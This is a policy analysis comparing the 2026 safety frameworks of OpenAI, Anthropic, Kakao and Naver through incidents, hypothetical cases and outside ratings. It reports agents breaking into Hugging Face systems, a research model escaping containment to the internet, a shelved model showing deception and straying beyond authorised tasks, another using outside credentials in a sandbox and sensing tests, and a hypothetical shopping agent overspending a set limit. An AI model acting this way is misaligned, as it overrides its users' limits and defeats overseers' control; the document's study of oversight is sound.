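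In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its red line. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring the company to implement Critical safeguards before continuing development.

The same question soon arose about another model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of cyber capability. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses.

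OpenAI had by then also paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document at the same time.

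On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Among other things, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), less than four weeks after the first warning.

The safeguards had improved. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But the framework sets no passing score for either test, so an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5% was enough, even taking OpenAI's other filters into account.

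The framework clearly required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI also kept its promise to halt. Version 2 details security controls only for High models, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical but did not. Instead, it worked out the protections over several weeks while part of Astra's development continued. This looks like a partial halt, although the framework called for a full one. OpenAI could reply that work under the new controls already met a Critical standard. The two-week pause was a response to the incident, and the longer hold on the largest run seems to have been OpenAI's own choice.

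It was also unclear who was applying the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

OpenAI then shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The framework requires protection against a misbehaving model at this level of cyber capability but sets no alignment score, so OpenAI itself chose the standard that stopped the release.

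In another pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a containment failure gave a research model limited access to the internet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

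These measures go beyond Version 2, which mentions limits on internet access only as an example of a possible safeguard. They also apply to training, which the 2025 framework covered in little detail. Until OpenAI finishes the new framework, however, some of its most specific safety rules will not be in the document that defines its thresholds.

### Anthropic's autumn: a low rating and a delay

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), the model used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. However, its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than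 those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The RSP includes assessing and reporting risk, but the "low" rating is Anthropic's own judgement.

The same release raised a question about Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met this threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, it told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true, because the filing was based on future models and Anthropic's overall rate of progress. A company can therefore meet the threshold before any of its models does, which is very different from the original idea of testing a model and then applying the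 matching safeguards.

On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called its new actions "voluntary and unilateral". Amodei presented them as first steps towards principles he wants in law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

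## Where the frameworks part, and what outsiders found

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it also held back every product that would have run on that model. Kakao and Naver, by contrast, make most of their safety decisions one product at a time. The table compares the four current documents, though the Kakao row relies on summaries and press reports.

| Document | Scope | Catastrophic risk | Most specific commitment |
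|---|---|---|---|
| Kakao ASI 2.0 (October 2026) | Kakao's AI systems, with a new focus on agents | No category in the published summaries | Complete a checklist before launching or updating an AI service |
| Naver ASF 2.0 (July 2026) | AI services and the models inside them | Covers threats to life, but names neither weapons nor loss of control | Assess the impact of the highest-risk services before launch |
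| Anthropic RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models | Capability thresholds, including for biological weapons and AI research | Publish risk reports, with rules for outside review |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Severe harm from frontier models | High and Critical thresholds in three areas | Withhold a High model until it has safeguards, and halt development at Critical |

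A specific commitment can still be weak. Kakao's is the easiest to check, since a signed checklist either exists or doesn't, but a company can fill it in and launch anyway. OpenAI's promise could stop a release, but OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough. Two hypothetical cases make the differences clearer.

### A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot. Its testers find that the model can help people with basic laboratory training solve problems that would otherwise have stopped them from producing a known pathogen.

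This is almost exactly OpenAI's High threshold. Under its own rules, OpenAI would have to protect the model more strongly against theft. It would also have to keep the model from outsiders until it judged its safeguards sufficient, unless it used the exception for competitors' releases.

Anthropic's 2024 policy would have required a fixed set of protections. The current policy requires Anthropic to assess the danger and report on it, but the corresponding safeguards are mostly recommendations, and Anthropic's conditional promise to delay might not apply. Anthropic would probably protect the model anyway, as it has done with comparable models since May 2025.

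At Naver, the service team would identify the danger under the category of life and physical safety of members of society. A widely used, high-impact chatbot needs suitable safety measures before launch, so Naver could not ignore the finding. But ASF 2.0 does not specify those measures or instruct anyone to test for weapons risks. Naver sorts service risks into 110 detailed items, according to 유's *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로* (2026). Weapons may be among them, but ASF 2.0 does not include the list.

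Naver's older framework, the *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), gave a clearer answer. It used "biochemical weaponization" as its example of a special use and called for safeguards to keep such abilities out of general-purpose systems. Naver would have withheld the chatbot until those safeguards worked.

Kakao has published the least about this case. Its AI Safety team would review the model until the risk was "acceptable", but Kakao has not defined that word for weapons. The five risk areas in Kakao ASI 2.0 would not help much, because they concern agents that stray from their instructions, and this model does exactly what the user asks. Kakao's best protection is its filters, which are outside the framework. Kakao describes them as working in real time, and they might well catch the request inside KakaoTalk, but they would not apply to a downloaded copy of the model.

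### A shopping agent that overspends

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for no more than 100,000 won. The agent finds a pair for 90,000, adds express delivery and a returns plan, and pays 120,000.

Kakao has thought most about this kind of mistake. On 15 October, two days after its conference, it announced that it had completed its new principles and the guide for applying them. It has linked its five risk areas to controls such as human supervision, emergency stops and limits on access, according to 박's *"AI 에이전트 확산 대응"…카카오, 윤리 원칙·이행 가이드 공개* (2026). Teams will use a new checklist, due by the end of the year, to describe their service, review the risks and then confirm that the necessary controls are in place. A team that uses it properly should notice before launch that the agent can exceed a spending limit.

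The approval step in Kanana Space would also prevent the overspend if the user read the total. Kakao's published material does not specify who pays the extra 20,000 won or how many such errors would make Kakao suspend the agent.

Naver would treat the loss as damage to a user's economic value. In its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), the company promises to design services to guard against economic harm, whether the cause is inside or outside the service. It also promises to provide channels for complaints and to continue evaluating services after launch. If the team expected a high impact, it would have to set up safeguards in advance. Naver's matrix considers how widely people use a service, so it can account for the greater harm when a fault that overcharges one user 20,000 won occurs in a service with millions of users. But the framework doesn't require a spending cap or the user's approval,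 even though Naver already runs a shopping agent.

The American frameworks do not apply to a loss of about $14. OpenAI's definition of severe economic damage starts in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That threshold is reasonable for a document about catastrophes, and Anthropic and OpenAI can handle such faults under their ordinary product rules. The behaviour still matters to them, because a model that ignores a spending limit may also ignore more important limits. Similar behaviour was reportedly among the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

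Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the university KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI and found that a person usually gives final approval for payments and other actions with large effects. In some, a separate permission system controlled access to personal data instead of the AI model, as 최 (2026) reported in *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대*. A separate permission system would also solve the shoe problem, because the payment system would block any payment above 100,000 won, whatever the agent decided. None of the four documents is known to require this design.

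Eight of the 15 organisations were unsure how the rules divide responsibility among the parties, and seven worried about how much of a user's authority they could hand to an AI. South Korea's privacy regulator plans to publish guidance on agents and personal data at the end of the year.

### Do companies behind the frontier need thresholds?

The case against thresholds for Kakao and Naver is that their own models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that when they use a stronger model from another company, its developer has already tested it and added safeguards. The first claim is very plausible for Kakao's smallest models, designed for phones. The second is somewhat persuasive for ChatGPT in KakaoTalk, because OpenAI has to apply its safeguards before any outside company gets the model.

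Testing for catastrophic risks is also expensive. Kim Myung-joo, director of the Korea AI Safety Institute, said that evaluating whether a model helps with dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from evaluating addiction among teenagers, and that longer tests of agents need more computing power (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). A company with weak models could better spend that money on fixing the faults its users encounter.

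But somebody has to check that the models are too weak to meet a capability threshold, and the answer changes as they improve. Meeting the threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against others. Anthropic first applied its stronger weapons protections in May 2025, so a company 18 months behind would reach the same point in November 2026.

Defenders of the first view can reply that one more such model adds little danger if others are already available. That is a good argument when people can download equally capable models without safeguards, but it is much weaker if the other developers still restrict theirs.

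Open release is the biggest problem for the idea that upstream safeguards are enough. Kakao published two Kanana-2 models for anyone to download on 28 July 2026. Users can run such models without Kakao's filters and retrain them to refuse less, and Kakao cannot recall the copies. These two have only 1.3 and 3 billion parameters, so the danger is probably slight. The concern would be more serious if Kakao published its 155-billion-parameter model in the same way, and Kakao itself would be the upstream developer responsible for it.

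Combined models create a different gap. Naver accepts in ASF 2.0 that a review must examine risks arising from how models work together. Each developer may have tested its own model without knowing what another company would connect to it, and some parts have no supplier monitoring their use. Naver Cloud, for example, used open-source video and audio encoders in its entry for the government's home-grown AI programme. These components turn images and sound into data a language model can process. The science ministry dropped the company in January 2026 because it had not trained the model from newly initialised weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Encoders pose little danger themselves, but the case shows that a company can build on outside parts that come with no safety framework from their supplier.

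Kim Myung-joo told 김 that the same AI can get different safety results in English and Korean. A safeguard that an American developer tested mainly in English may therefore protect KakaoTalk's users less well than its test scores indicate.

Agents are a weaker argument for catastrophic-risk thresholds. Most of their mistakes resemble the shoe purchase and are best addressed with better permissions. Cyberattacks are the exception, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that even a frontier developer with a detailed framework may fail to contain its agents. Naver will presumably have to measure how well its government cybersecurity model can carry out attacks anyway, so it could easily state in advance which results would lead it to restrict access to the model or stop its release.

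A company's need for thresholds therefore depends more on what it releases than on its rank. OpenAI's full procedure would be wasteful for a model that runs on a phone. Kakao and Naver could adopt a much shorter rule under which they test their largest models, and any model trained for cyberattack, before release, and state in advance which results would stop the release.

Leaving the matter to upstream developers also lets them write the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body, provisionally called SAFA, to agree on how to test frontier models and respond to accidents. 김's *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'* (2026) reports that it could start work late this year or early next. Kim Myung-joo argued there that Korea needs both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it to take part in international discussions on AI governance.

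### What outside reviewers have scored

Outside reviewers have written a good deal about the American companies but very little about the Korean ones. In its December 2025 comparison, which included Naver's 2024 framework but not Kakao, METR looked for common elements and gave no scores.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies on their risk management. In its early ratings, Anthropic came first of six companies with 2.22 out of 5 and OpenAI second with 1.61, Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director* reported in January 2025. SaferAI considered the companies' risk management generally weak. Neither Naver nor Kakao was among the six.

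Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI followed this with a more detailed study in December 2025. They scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Naver's 2024 framework was one of the twelve, and Kakao was again absent.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has a panel of experts grade companies on what they do as well as what they write. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, the highest grade among eight companies. The index did not cover Naver or Kakao.

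These reviewers chose developers of leading models or companies with a framework for severe risks. Kakao was neither, so its absence doesn't mean it scored badly. The absence is evidence about the kind of document Kakao has written, but not about how well its checklist or filters work.

These findings are further limited because Naver, Kakao and Anthropic all replaced or rewrote their documents in 2026. Of the four current frameworks, only OpenAI's was in force when the reviewers did their work. Naver's score in the SaferAI study is for a framework it has since abandoned, and Anthropic's grades predate its decision to drop the unconditional pause.

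The most useful Korean review, the Software Policy & Research Institute's *Corporate Efforts for Responsible AI and Implications* (2024), is older still. It compared foreign and Korean companies through case studies but did not score them. It found that foreign companies concentrated on malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons, while Korean companies assessed each project by its purpose and features. Naver's timetable for testing models resembled those of Anthropic and Google. The review concluded that Korean companies were still mostly issuing ethics guidelines, whereas foreign companies had begun to add technical measures. It described Kakao's ethics committee and principles but not Kakao ASI, which Kakao announced the month the review was published.

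That gap between Korean and foreign companies has narrowed in one respect, since Kakao now has filters and its own testing platform. But it has widened in another, because Naver no longer has the testing timetable that made it resemble the frontier developers.

In November 2024 six Korean companies, including Naver and Kakao, also reported their own progress on the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a public event (Asia Economy's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"*). Their reports are useful for learning what the companies think they have done, but they are not outside assessments.

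### Kakao's own test of Kanana-2

Kakao has published test results, although the international ratings do not cover it. Its evaluation platform tests models under controlled conditions. 박 reported from the October conference that development teams use the scores for reference and that the company keeps the records to guide later decisions. The platform uses AssurAI and a second dataset that Kakao built around its own services and Korean society.

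In August 2026 Kakao compared the two open Kanana-2 models with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models of similar size in a safety assessment. The Kanana-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.70 overall, against 0.68 for Gemma and 0.58 for Qwen. The version with 3 billion parameters also scored 0.70, against 0.66 for Gemma and 0.62 for Qwen (Kim, 2026, *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment*).

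Kakao grouped AssurAI's 35 risk categories into five kinds of harm: social risks, sexual content and child protection, crime and illegal activity, violence, and violations of rights. An AI model marked the answers against preset criteria, according to 변's *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다* (2026). Kakao reported 9,560 test items, fewer than the 11,480 in the complete dataset, and did not explain the difference.

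The lead over Qwen is fairly large, but the smaller model leads Gemma by only 0.02. Kakao ran the test, helped write the questions and chose the competitors. An AI judge can also make systematic mistakes, and press reports give no margin of error. The scores are still reasonable evidence that Kanana-2 handles ordinary harmful requests in Korean about as well as similar small models, and perhaps better.

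Kakao's results are not evidence about catastrophic risk. The crime category may include some questions about weapons, but Kakao did not report a separate result for them or measure how much a novice could achieve with the model's help. The test also did not cover agents, which Kakao plans to add later along with models that handle images and sound. Kakao announced the results three weeks after it had released the models, and its promise to test before release applies to future models.

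### The Korea AI Safety Institute's work with Kakao and Naver

Kakao has also let the government examine its models. On 29 December 2025 the science ministry published South Korea's first safety evaluation of a home-grown AI model, Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which it carried out with the Korea AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association. The model scored higher on various safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

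This result deserves more weight than Kakao's own comparison because Kakao did not run the test. But both foreign models dated from 2024, so they were a fairly easy standard by the end of 2025. Publishing the result was a welcome change from January 2025, when Kim Myung-joo told Asia Economy that the institute would keep its evaluations confidential.

Kakao and the institute have since signed an agreement and continue to evaluate Kakao's AI services and technology together, according to 박. Kakao does not seem to have published the methods or results. Kim Myung-joo's seat on Kakao's advisory panel gives the company expert advice, but it also means that the head of the country's public evaluator helps shape the rules of a company whose products the institute tests.

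Much less is known about the institute's work with Naver. In early 2025 Kim planned to work with Naver, Kakao and LG AI Research to develop a system for managing AI risks, and Naver lists the institute among its partners in ASF 2.0. The institute evaluates models in the home-grown AI programme, but Naver Cloud left it in January 2026. There appears to be no published evaluation of a Naver model comparable to the one for Kanana.

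By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 AI models, all after release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that South Korea had no procedure for checking a model before release, and contrasted this with government testing of unreleased models in the United States. In November Kim said the institute had taken part in evaluations before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use. Those evaluations may have covered particular services rather than unreleased models, which would explain the apparent contradiction.

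The institute supplies evidence, and the company or the government decides what to do with it. The institute cannot approve or block a release. It also depends on developers for access, and Kim told 김 that companies don't invite an evaluation just because the institute wants one. He wants to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. Digital Today reported that the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2026 to share methods for evaluating models in high-risk fields. The institute has also asked the government for a sealed test facility that Korean companies could share, where a dangerous model could not reach outside networks.
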